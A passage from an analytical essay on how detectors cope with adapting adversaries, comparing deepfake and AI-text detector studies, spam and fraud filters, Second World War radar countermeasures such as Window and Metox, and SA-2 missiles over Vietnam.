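| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so the open-source detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real media from fake. (The paper's summary reports a 50% drop for video, but the drop calculated from its scores is 41%.) When the researchers retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the detectors regained much of their lost performance on video and audio. Performance on images improved less, probably because the collection had too few of them.

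The collection is harder to classify than typical social media content, since users often submitted items they couldn't judge for themselves. The commercial detectors' score for audio may also be too high, because when a recording's origin was unclear, the researchers labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Part of the loss on images came from the detectors rather than the fakes. One simple open-source detector had an accuracy of 63%, barely better than the 61% from calling every image fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised the accuracy of the same approach to 81%, close to the best commercial detector's 82%.

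*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents since 2018. Several vendors claimed accuracy above 98%, but four of the nine commercial image tools scored below 65%. Labelling everything fake would have been 86% accurate on the images and 82% on the videos. Four image tools beat that baseline, but none of the three video tools did. The most accurate image tool, Reality Defender, reached 93.5%, which works out to 11 misses among 199 fakes and 4 false alarms among 32 real images.

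Two of the three video tools made opposite kinds of errors. Hive Moderation missed 93 of 141 fakes and flagged 3 of 32 genuine videos, while AI or Not missed 24 fakes and flagged 19 genuine videos. Lin and colleagues describe Hive's main error as flagging real videos, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with it mostly missing fakes. Hive had the highest AUROC of the three, so a lower threshold would probably have helped, but an ordinary user can't know where to set it.

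In November 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues still found this gap when they tested eight detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* All eight did worse than on their usual test sets, and one fell from 99% accuracy to 69%. Detectors that the researchers trained on their own, more varied collection generally did better on these clips.

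Regular updates also help. BitMind, which sells a deepfake detector, runs a competition in which some participants generate fakes and others try to detect them, and it uses the results to build new versions of the detector. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, compared successive versions on fakes from generators that were missing from the oldest version's training data. AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

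BitMind's April 2026 version also scored 0.822 on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, above the 0.79 of the best commercial detector in the original test. But that test used detectors from December 2024, so BitMind had 16 more months to prepare for the same fakes. When set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught only 24% of the fake videos. At that setting, if one video in a thousand were fake, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

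### New generators and ordinary editing

Most of these tests provide little evidence about adaptation, because a detector can fail on a new deepfake whose maker never thought about detection. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with two collections of webcam videos, made about six months apart with different generators. Other researchers had made the fakes for study and did not try to evade this detector.

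A detector trained on the older collection caught 98.7% of the older fakes but only 64.2% of the newer ones. Its false alarm rate rose much less, from 2.7% to 4.2%. About half of the newer fakes were made by a program that animates a single photograph, a kind of fake absent from the older collection. A detector trained on the newer collection caught 99.2% of the newer fakes. The old detector was therefore outdated after six months, but the newer fakes were no harder to detect for a detector trained on similar ones.

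Developers of video generators want their output to look real. When they fix an unnatural mouth or a blurred edge, they also remove a clue that some detector relied on. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) reports that earlier chronological tests found significant drops in detector performance when generators changed to a very different design. Detectors would then lose performance suddenly after long stable periods, rather than declining steadily.

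Social media features that people use to chat or look better can also make detectors less accurate. Some video sites let viewers' comments scroll across the picture. When Yang and colleagues added such comments to test videos, one detector's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 44.6%. Heavy skin smoothing, a common beauty filter, raised another detector's miss rate from 27% to 39%. Including text and stickers in the training data raised accuracy on real clips by only about 5%, so they explain only part of the loss of accuracy.

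Some detectors may never have been as good as their scores suggested. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts, which are accidental differences between the real and fake items in a test set. A detector that relied on them would fail on circulating media from its first day in use. The drone radio classifier failed in the same way when Shulman tested it on whole recordings.

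### Machine-written text, plain and altered

Detectors of AI-written text are very accurate when nobody has altered the text to avoid detection. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent language models, and both classified all 400 correctly. Accuracy varies much more when someone alters the text. The table shows the share of AI text that detectors missed in two studies from 2026.

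| Study | Detector | Missed, plain | Missed, altered | How the text was altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 10% | Imitation of a human author |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 1% | 11% | Imitation of a human author |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | Imitation of a human author |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 13.5% | 96.6% | Commercial humanizer |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% | Commercial humanizer |

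Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, which detect machine-written text. It had three language models write 297 passages from a short prompt and another 297 in the style of particular authors. The detectors performed worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. Of 495 human passages, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 and the other two detectors flagged none.

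Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model polish or rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers. They then ran the results through a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. The figures in the table are for abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The miss rates before humanizing are high partly because they include abstracts that the model had only polished. Of the new abstracts that the model wrote from the articles, Pangram missed 2.7% and GPTZero 14.9%.

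Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that the model had polished without seeing the article. Whether these are correct detections or false alarms depends on whether the university bans AI editing. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015.

Other studies disagree about humanizers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI text. Pangram's miss rate stayed low after a humanizer had rewritten the AI text, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were susceptible to the humanizer. But the study used a different humanizer, and results can vary widely between humanizers. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed results for 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors in October 2026. On average, the detectors gave the rewritten texts a probability of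 human authorship that ranged from 0.13 for one humanizer to 0.96 for another.

The humanizer that scored 0.13 came from the same company as the one that got almost everything past Pangram and GPTZero in the study by Karr and colleagues. Detector makers may have caught up quickly between the two studies, but this is only a guess, because the studies also used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different settings.

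Humanizers can also damage the text. In the October data, each humanizer changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. An error such as a wrong date may matter more to a company that publishes the text than to a student.

Newer detectors have regained accuracy on text with simpler alterations. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested six such alterations, each on about 1,500 AI-written texts. Pangram 4 flagged every altered text, while an older detector, EditLens, flagged between 0% and 96% depending on the alteration. Pangram 4 also raised no false alarms on 10,000 web pages from 2019.

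Those web pages were unaltered, however, so Pangram 4 may have recognised just the alteration rather than AI writing. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, examined this problem by altering human and AI texts in the same way. They set nine other detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, and in the worst case a detector flagged every altered human text. They also found that ordinary paraphrasing no longer hides AI text from most detectors, although all nine caught somewhat less of it after paraphrasing.

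Pangram says that some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they raise more false alarms. If this is true, part of the miss rate is the company's choice. The choice is sensible because false accusations by teachers harm honest students, but it makes it easier to evade detection with a good humanizer.

Detectors can also miss new kinds of text that no humanizer has altered. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often label the output of base models as human. Base models have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly recognise traces of that further training. If so, a company that changed how it trains its chatbots could accidentally make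 detectors less accurate.

### Writers who do not hide

Humanizers are easy to buy, but many people who break a rule against AI writing don't seem to use one. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. It flagged almost none of the essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, though all had signed a statement that they had not used AI.

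The true share of applicants who used AI is probably higher, because Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence. This method leaves out partial use and would have missed most essays disguised with a humanizer. They therefore cannot say what fraction of AI users tried to hide it.

The admissions office ran no detector, so applicants had less reason to adapt than students whose university checks every essay. They still had some reason, because staff could often recognise AI writing and each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. But applicants were unlikely to learn about this penalty, since rejected applicants don't usually find out why they were rejected.

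Under the mixture formula, a detector's overall catch rate depends heavily on the share of users who adapt. With the miss rates that Karr and colleagues measured for Pangram, a detector would catch 86.5% of AI text if nobody used a humanizer, 78% if a tenth of AI users did, and 45% if half did. A university's detector could therefore work well for years and then catch much less AI text because students had told one another about a humanizer, even if neither tool had changed.

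### Why spam and fraud filters have lasted

Spam and fraud filters have been useful for decades. The usual explanation is that users and chargebacks constantly supply labels, operators update the filters often, attackers have to work at scale, and many attackers never adapt.

The evidence on labels and updates is mixed. Labels clearly help when a detector has fallen behind, as retraining showed for deepfake videos and recordings. But fraud labels from chargebacks can arrive months late, and retraining gave the isolation forests only a small advantage. Text detectors identify plain AI text nearly perfectly without user reports, because their makers can generate as many labelled examples as they like. A steady supply of examples seems to matter more than their source.

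Spam filters probably benefit a great deal from the number of copies spammers send. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a message and one recipient in 10,000 reports it. After 50,000 copies, the provider has about five reports and can block the other 95%. When someone sends a single deepfake to a company's finance department, the defender has no earlier reports to act on. This may be one reason deepfake detectors have done worse than spam filters, though they also face more varied material.

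Humanizers complicate this argument because a student with one essay benefits from work that the seller does for thousands of customers. But because humanizers are sold to the public, detector makers can also buy them and train on their output. The attacker's advantage then depends on whether the seller or the detector maker updates faster.

The admissions essays support the idea that many people never adapt, at least where nobody checks. Comparable evidence for spammers and card fraudsters is harder to find, since those who adapt successfully are the least likely to be recorded. Mail providers and banks also have other defences, such as blocking senders with bad reputations or asking customers to confirm payments, so the long success of the whole defence doesn't prove that the machine-learning detectors have stayed as effective.

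Attackers who don't adapt can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 950 fraudsters each try to steal $100 using familiar methods, while 50 others adapt and each try to steal $2,000. If the bank's model stops 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, it stops 91% of the attempts but protects only 57% of the money.

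## Radar and its countermeasures in the Second World War

Human operators read the radars of the Second World War without machine learning, but their adversaries had much the same choices as a drone pilot or a fraudster has now. Historians also have records from both sides and can check Allied crews' reports against German logs, while today's defenders rarely see their adversaries' records.

### Metre-wave radar in the Bay of Biscay

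From 1940, German submarines (U-boats) sailed from ports in occupied France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. They couldn't stay underwater the whole way, because they ran on batteries when submerged and had to surface to recharge them with their diesel engines. By the end of 1941, crews had learned to surface at night, when aircraft could not see them.

The ASV Mark II, a British airborne radar, could find U-boats in the dark. It worked at a wavelength of about 1.5 metres and had a nominal range of 10 miles, though McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, puts its realistic range at about five. It lost the target in the last mile, so the aircraft also needed a searchlight, the Leigh Light, to attack. Bombers with both devices officially began night patrols over the Bay in June 1942.

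The Germans had recovered a Mark II set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring, and they soon worked out what was happening. French firms already made a suitable receiver, called Metox. U-boats began to carry it in the summer of 1942, and it came into wide use that autumn.

A warning receiver has an advantage over a radar because it needs only the outward signal, whose strength falls with the square of the distance. The radar needs the echo, which spreads out again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker, but the signal that reaches the U-boat is only four times weaker. The U-boats' Metox receiver could detect the radar from 10 to 15 miles away. An aircraft flying at 150 knots took about four minutes to close from 15 miles to five, by which time the U-boat could have dived.

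Allied analysts measured the success of the patrols by the operational sweep rate, which corrects the number of sightings for the amount of flying and the number of U-boats present:

sweep rate = (sightings × area of the Bay) / (flying hours × U-boats present)

In September 1942, crews made 39 sightings in 4,100 hours, with an average of 5.8 U-boats in a search area of 130,000 square miles. By the formula, a perfect searcher would have had to cover 213 square miles an hour to make as many sightings. The table applies the formula to McCue's monthly data. One column uses U-boat numbers from the war diary of Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, and the other uses the Allies' wartime estimates.

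| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | Sweep rate, German records | Sweep rate, Allied estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 249 | 433 |
| July | 20 | 3,750 | 172 | 173 |
| August | 37 | 3,200 | 281 | 273 |
| September | 39 | 4,100 | 213 | 206 |
| October | 18 | 4,100 | 61 | 82 |
| November | 19 | 4,600 | 61 | 60 |
| December | 14 | 3,400 | 59 | 67 |
| January 1943 | 10 | 3,130 | 61 | 59 |
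| February | 32 | 4,400 | 94 | 158 |
| March | 42 | 4,600 | 104 | 148 |
| April | 52 | 4,200 | 156 | 230 |
| May | 98 | 5,350 | 210 | 298 |
| June | 60 | 5,900 | 181 | 331 |
| July | 81 | 8,700 | 118 | 242 |
| August | 7 | 7,000 | 24 | 87 |
| September | 21 | 8,000 | 38 | 98 |
| October | 12 | 6,000 | 25 | 65 |
| November | 7 | 7,000 | 16 | 52 |
| December | 15 | 6,000 | 36 | 93 |
| January 1944 | 22 | 5,000 | 51 | 143 |

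The two columns agree quite well until early 1943. After that, the Allies overestimated how fast U-boats crossed the Bay of Biscay, so they underestimated how many were in it and thought their patrols were two or three times as effective as they really were.

By German figures, the sweep rate fell by 71% between September and October 1942, just as Metox receivers were spreading. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, blamed the new receivers for Coastal Command's loss of success that autumn. The US Navy analysts Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike were less sure. In their 1946 account, available on ibiblio as *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, they noted that aircraft near Trinidad still did better with radar than without it, with sweep rates of 241 and 127 respectively between August 1942 and January 1943. In the monthly figures, the advantage had gone by December,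 but there were only two radar contacts in each of December and January.

Sternhell and Thorndike suggested that Metox had worked partly through its psychological effect on crews. The Leigh Light may have frightened crews into surfacing by day, when aircraft could see them, and confidence in Metox may then have led them to return to the safer habit of surfacing at night. If so, even a poor receiver could have lowered the sweep rate. Shorter days explain much less of the drop. McCue found that day length accounted for only 14% of the variation in the sweep rate, and the drop remained after he adjusted for the season.

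### Ten-centimetre radar and the wrong explanations

The British responded with a radar that worked at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not receive. Patrols with the new set began in early 1943, almost three years after the invention of the magnetron, the valve that made such short waves practical. The U-boats had no warning of these aircraft. By May the sweep rate was back to 210, almost exactly its level before Metox.

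German air force scientists got one of the new 10-centimetre radars almost at once, from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. Sternhell and Thorndike date the find to March 1943, while other histories put the crash in early February. But U-boat command did not realise until September that aircraft were using 10-centimetre radar against its boats. McCue cites two other wartime analysts, Philip Morse and George Kimball, who suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the German air and naval staffs.

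In the meantime the navy looked for other causes. Suspecting an infrared detector, it painted U-boats to hide their heat, but the paint made them easier to find by radar. In May it tried out an early version of a new receiver, Naxos, that should have picked up 10-centimetre signals. The receiver was so insensitive that it detected none, and the Germans took this as evidence that there were none. They then decided that aircraft were homing on the strong radio waves that Metox gave off. Tests showed that this was possible, a British prisoner said it was true, and in August Dönitz ordered his crews to switch Metox off.

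Dönitz probably increased the number of sightings by making another wrong guess. In April 1943 he assumed that aircraft would find U-boats by day or night, so he told the crews to cross the Bay on the surface in daylight and fight back with their guns. From June they crossed in groups. Lookouts can see a surfaced submarine without radar, so the new set was not the only reason for the 239 sightings between May and July. Allied codebreakers, who could read German naval signals for most of 1943, may also have helped direct the patrols. According to ibiblio's *ASW 6*, more than a quarter of the attacks in July sank their target, and on 30 July British aircraft and ships destroyed a whole group of three.

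Dönitz then ordered his crews to stay submerged as much as possible, and the sweep rate fell from 118 in July to 24 in August. This 80% drop was proportionally the largest in the series, and the change in tactics required no new equipment. Sternhell and Thorndike attribute only a small part of the drop to receivers.

Crossing the Bay submerged slowed U-boats and left them less time to hunt ships in the Atlantic. McCue built a mathematical model of the campaign to estimate the effect. In its basic version, U-boats sank 1,707 merchant ships between January 1942 and January 1944. The total fell to 1,568 if they always surfaced as little as possible while crossing. (McCue's text gives the decrease as almost 40 ships, but the difference between the totals is 139.) It rose to 1,822 if they always crossed on the surface and accepted the losses.

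In the same model, the six-month mistake did Germany surprisingly little harm. With a working Naxos in April 1943 instead of October, U-boats would have sunk only seven more ships. Repairs and refuelling at sea limited them far more than radar did. The result depends on McCue's assumptions about how well Naxos worked, but it is a reason not to judge a countermeasure by the detection rate alone.

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Naxos. When they heard of it in December 1943, some squadrons switched off their radars for fear of giving themselves away. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated the receiver's effect on night patrols over the Bay between October and January. Based on earlier results, crews should have made 149 contacts. They sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable U-boats disappeared from the radar before anyone saw them. Naxos had therefore cut sightings by at most 69%.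 Radar was still usually several times better than searching by eye, so switching it off usually reduced sightings further.

From early 1944, U-boats increasingly used the snorkel, a tube that let them run their diesels just below the surface. ibiblio's *ASW 7* describes it as a very poor radar target, even at short range. The snorkel was much harder to counter than Metox, because the Allies couldn't make up for the loss of a surfaced target by changing wavelength.

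McCue also tried to measure the pace of the contest statistically. On average, the effect of an innovation by either side reversed within one to two months, although it later swung back and forth. This agrees well with the officers' estimates from Ukraine, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 24 monthly values and a handful of innovations.

### Sixteen months without Window

Over Germany, British bombers were the ones trying to get past radar. German controllers used ground radar to track one bomber and one night fighter at a time and guide the fighter to the bomber. The fighter then closed in with its own radar, the Lichtenstein. Both radars worked at wavelengths of a little over half a metre.

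A strip of metal foil half a wavelength long resonates with the radar signal and returns a strong echo for its size. Strips about 27 centimetres long suited both German radars, and a bundle of them produced an echo much like a bomber's. If 700 bombers each drop a bundle a minute and each cloud of foil lasts 15 minutes, the radar operators have 10,500 false echoes to search through.

Britain had this device, codenamed Window, more than a year before using it. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, traces the delay in detail. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942, then withdrew approval when Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, pointed out that it would also affect the radar in night fighters. German bombers could copy the foil and use it over Britain.

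Window did not stay secret for long. It became common gossip in the Royal Air Force and even inspired a newspaper cartoon. In October 1942, British intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had considered using foil themselves but had held back for the same reason, so each side was keeping a secret the other already knew.

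The British postponed Window again that November, and in the spring of 1943 they decided to wait until the invasion of Sicily was under way. By then they had a supply problem as well as a fear of copying. Officials learned at a conference in April 1943 that factories had made too little foil and had cut it to the wrong size. Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, recalled a shortage of suitable plant in his memoirs, which Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* reproduces. He also wrote that he had "continually pressed" for Window, but Webster and Frankland found little sign of this in the records for 1942. The deputy he sent to the November meeting did not press for it.

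A growing force can save more bombers by holding a countermeasure back until it flies more sorties. Suppose that foil lowers losses by two percentage points for four months, until the enemy learns to counter it. A force that flies 2,000 sorties a month saves 160 bombers, while one that flies 4,000 saves 320. Bomber Command was growing fast, so it could gain by waiting, provided that the Germans did not learn to counter foil in the meantime. But it was certain to lose more bombers while it waited, and the threat that justified the delay was shrinking. In June 1943 the Air Ministry halved its estimate of the number of long-range bombers that Germany could send against Britain in one maximum effort, from 150–200 to 75–100.

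Just before they finally approved Window, the Chiefs of Staff estimated that using it since April would have saved 286 bombers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, put the number at about 230. Both figures assumed that Window would have saved one in three of the bombers lost, and they differed only because the Chiefs of Staff counted 858 losses and Portal counted 682. Their rough agreement is therefore not independent evidence of how many bombers Window would have saved.

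### Bomber losses before and after the foil

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg with Window, and 12 (1.5%) failed to return. Three nights later, 17 of 787 (2.2%) were lost. The table uses Webster and Frankland's figures to compare the major raids of three campaigns.

| Campaign | Sorties | Missing | Missing rate | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr, March–July 1943, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% | 11.5% |
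| Hamburg and after, July–November 1943 | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Berlin and other cities, November 1943–March 1944 | 20,224 | 1,047 | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In the four months after Window was introduced, the missing rate was only 13% lower than before, rather than a third lower. If Window had been no more effective than that from April to July, the delay would have led to the loss of about 115 of the 858 bombers, rather than 286.

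This probably understates its effect. After Hamburg the bombers flew deeper into Germany, which gave night fighters more time to find them, and Webster and Frankland think that losses would have risen without foil. They support this well by comparing the heavy bombers with Mosquitoes, small and fast bombers that flew too far apart for foil to protect them. Mosquito losses on independent raids were higher than during the Ruhr campaign, while heavy bomber losses fell. The drop in damage is harder to interpret because anti-aircraft guns caused most of the damage, and the Ruhr had an unusual number of guns.

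The Germans had begun to adapt by the second raid on Hamburg. Controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole stream. Under a scheme called Wild Boar, single-engined fighters hunted by eye over the target, where fires and searchlights lit the bombers from below. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed the scheme on 27 June, four weeks before the British first dropped Window foil. Window gave the German air force a strong reason to expand it.

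By the end of August these methods were working well. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin without using radar. In the worst raid of the period, also against Berlin, 7.7% of the bombers failed to return.

The British in turn tried to confuse the controllers with decoy raids, jamming and false radio instructions. During an attack on Ludwigshafen in November, false instructions led most German night fighters to land, and the British lost only one bomber. Decoys were less reliable. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist, thought that the controllers would always recover from a deception eventually, so the bombers should finish their attack before then. Losses in October fitted this idea. Smaller raids by Lancasters usually had low losses, such as 0.8% at Hagen and 1.2% at Stuttgart,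 while raids by 500 or more aircraft lost about 5%. Harris still preferred large raids, which dropped more bombs.

### The SN-2 radar

Germany also countered Window with a new night-fighter radar, the SN-2, which had a wavelength of about 3.3 metres. Foil has to be about 1.65 metres long to resonate at that wavelength, six times the length of the strips the British were dropping, so ordinary Window hardly affected it. Night-fighter units began to receive the set in autumn 1943 and had it in large numbers by early 1944.

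British losses then reached their peak. In February 1944, the British lost 78 of 823 bombers in a raid on Leipzig, and on 30 March they lost 95 of 795, or 12%, in a raid on Nuremberg. The SN-2's share of these losses is hard to isolate because several other things had also changed. The targets were far away, repeated attacks on Berlin let the defenders concentrate, and many of the British crews were new. At Nuremberg the bombers flew in bright moonlight, so a fighter pilot could see them without radar. Webster and Frankland attribute that winter's losses to geography and weather as well as better German methods, and do not quantify any one cause.

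The British had no SN-2 to examine until 13 July 1944, when the crew of a Ju 88 night fighter got lost and landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Within about two weeks, British bombers were dropping strips of foil long enough to affect the radar. The strips were easy to make, and the SN-2 had kept its advantage for about nine months mainly because the Allies did not know its wavelength.

The British had obtained a Lichtenstein by similar luck when a defecting crew flew another Ju 88 to Scotland in May 1943 (the Canadian history dates the landing to July). They had not yet used Window, so they could use the aircraft to confirm that the strips were the right length for the radar.

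### Flying bombs that could not respond

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried about 850 kilograms of explosive. Germany launched the first V-1s at London in June 1944 from ramps in northern France. An autopilot held the aircraft's course and height, and a small propeller in the nose measured the distance flown to determine when it should dive.

Basil Collier's official history, *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957), gives how many the defenders saw approaching and how many they brought down with fighters, guns and balloons.

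| Period | V-1s seen | Brought down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 1,241 | 42% |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 2,222 | 59% |
| September 1944–January 1945 | 638 | 403 | 63% |
| March 1945 | 125 | 91 | 73% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the guns, which destroyed 9% of the V-1s seen in the first period and 32% in the second. At first the guns were inland, where they and the fighters got in each other's way. In mid-July commanders moved them to the coast, gave them their own zone, and left the fighters to patrol in front of and behind it. The gunners were also receiving new American devices: a radar that followed the target automatically, an electrical predictor that worked out where to aim, and a proximity fuze.

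The predictor had to aim at where the V-1 would be when the shell arrived. At 350 miles an hour, a V-1 flew about 1.6 kilometres in the ten seconds that a shell might take to reach it. A bomber pilot could spoil this calculation by turning, but a V-1 flew straight. Fuze timing was a second source of error. If an ordinary time fuze went off a tenth of a second late, a shell moving at 500 metres a second burst 50 metres too far on. The proximity fuze removed this error by using a tiny radio transmitter and setting off the shell when it received a strong enough reflection from something nearby.

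Writers disagree about how quickly the guns improved. According to one widely quoted set of figures, they destroyed 17% of the V-1s that entered their zone in the first week on the coast, 60% by 23 August and 74% in the last week of that month. In *Scientists Against Time* (1946), James Phinney Baxter gives 24%, 46%, 67% and 79% for the last four weeks of the main attack. Some of the difference may arise because Baxter counts only V-1s that the guns engaged. Both sets of figures show a steep rise, but neither is a success rate for the defence as a whole.

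British intelligence had found evidence of the V-1 in 1943, and the radar, predictor and fuze were all in production before the first one landed. The defenders still had to put the equipment in the right place and teach people to use it. The gunners also had ideal conditions for learning, with about a hundred nearly identical targets a day. They could see immediately whether each shot had worked, which is better feedback than most fraud-detection teams get from their labels.

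The Germans could do very little to counter the defences while the ramps were in use. The V-1 had no pilot to notice the guns and fly around them. Its engine and airframe largely fixed its speed, and building a faster version would have meant changing a weapon already in mass production. Launch crews sometimes fired in salvos or waited for bad weather, but the ramps pointed toward London, so the defenders knew roughly which way the V-1s would come.

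The Germans also had no reliable way to see their results. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters that revealed where they came down, but British-controlled German spies in Britain sent misleading reports. Jones wrote in his memoir, *Most Secret War*, that the Germans trusted the spies and decided the radio measurements were wrong.

Allied troops overran the launch ramps in France by early September, less than two months after the guns had moved. The Germans then launched V-1s from bombers over the North Sea, which let them attack from the east, where there were fewer guns. The defenders answered this adaptation by moving guns up the east coast, and the bombers could launch only a small fraction as many V-1s as the ramps had. The guns could not stop the V-2, a rocket that fell faster than sound and first struck London on 8 September 1944. Its designers had been developing it for years before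 anyone fired at a V-1, so it was not a response to the guns.

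## Anti-aircraft missiles, roadside bombs and airport screening since 1965

American pilots could respond to the guided missiles they faced over North Vietnam, unlike the V-1, which could not respond to the guns that shot it down. Insurgents in Iraq later responded to radio jammers, and hijackers responded to airport metal detectors. Figures exist for all three cases, but few measure detection alone.

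### The SA-2 over North Vietnam

The SA-2 was a Soviet missile designed to destroy bombers that flew high and straight. According to Nalty's *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, an official US Air Force history, a ground radar tracked the target and the missile together, and a computer steered the missile by radio. A crew needed about 75 seconds to find an aircraft, lock on to it and launch. The radar signal changed 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and the steering signal began within four seconds after launch, so an aircraft with the right receiver got two warnings.

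On 24 July 1965, an SA-2 shot down an American F-4 fighter and damaged the three others flying with it. The table gives the missile's later record, from Werrell's *Archie to SAM* (2005). Linebacker I was the main bombing campaign of 1972, and Linebacker II was a shorter one that December.

| Period | Missiles fired per aircraft shot down | Aircraft shot down per 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | 5.6 |
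| 1966 | 35 | 2.9 |
| 1967 | 57 | 1.8 |
| 1968 | 107 | 0.9 |
| Linebacker I, 1972 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Linebacker II, December 1972 | 71 | 1.4 |

By this measure, the SA-2 lost more than four fifths of its effectiveness in three years. But North Vietnam also went from firing 30 missiles a month at first to about 270 a month from July 1966 to October 1967. The Americans were probably losing more aircraft to missiles each month as a result, since 270 missiles would shoot down nearly five aircraft at 57 missiles per aircraft, while 30 missiles would shoot down fewer than two at the 1965 rate.

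The two sides also disagreed about the counts. According to Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War*, North Vietnam claimed 1,046 aircraft from 5,800 launches, while the United States confirmed 205 losses to missiles. American airmen reported at least 9,400 missiles, the sum of Werrell's figures for 1965 to March 1968 and for the two campaigns of 1972. North Vietnam should have known best how many missiles it launched, and the United States how many aircraft it lost. Those two figures give about 28 missiles per aircraft over the whole war, while using American counts for both gives at least 46. Several pilots may have reported the same missile, and larger raids would have produced more duplicate reports, so part of the rise in the table could be false.

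Whatever its true level, the ratio is a poor measure of detection because it leaves out everything before launch. A crew that fires six missiles rather than one at an aircraft can raise the ratio even if its radar works perfectly.

### Jamming pods and radar hunters

American pilots first adapted by outmanoeuvring the missiles, but this required clear weather, strong nerves and seeing the missile in time. Other aircraft carried powerful jammers and circled at a distance. North Vietnam moved its missiles forward and sent fighters after the jamming aircraft, forcing them back to where they were less effective.

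From November 1965, American crews known as Wild Weasels located missile radars and led attacks on them. In spring 1966 they began using the Shrike, a missile that homed in on radar signals. The Shrike's seeker was also a detector, and the missile's success rate fell from 28% in 1966 to 18% in early 1967 as North Vietnamese crews learned to transmit less and to share the tracking among several radars. The Americans responded in March 1968 with a missile that could retain the location of a signal's source after the radar went silent.

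The best evidence on jamming comes from comparing the U.S. Air Force with the Navy. In January 1967 the Air Force began regular use of jamming pods hung beneath its fighters. The Navy did not adopt them. In the first nine months of that year, Air Force units with pods lost five aircraft in the most heavily defended part of North Vietnam, and the Navy lost about 20 there. Missiles' share of Air Force losses in that area fell from half the year before to about 16%, while their share of Navy losses stayed at about half. This comparison is more convincing than the yearly ratios because both services faced the same missiles in the same months, but Werrell doesn't report how many sorties each service flew there.

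The pods worked best when aircraft flew close together, but this made the aircraft easier for enemy fighters to attack. The pods also let pilots fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, above much of the gunfire, but bombs dropped from higher up were less accurate.

The number of aircraft hit by missiles understates their effect. To avoid missiles, pilots flew lower, where guns could reach them, and guns caused 72% of American losses over North Vietnam, compared with 19% for missiles. The Americans also had to send more escorts and jammers. Between April and October 1972, only 2,346 of the Air Force's 9,315 sorties over the North attacked ground targets, so each attacking aircraft needed about three others in support.

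### Time to prepare, rules and shortages

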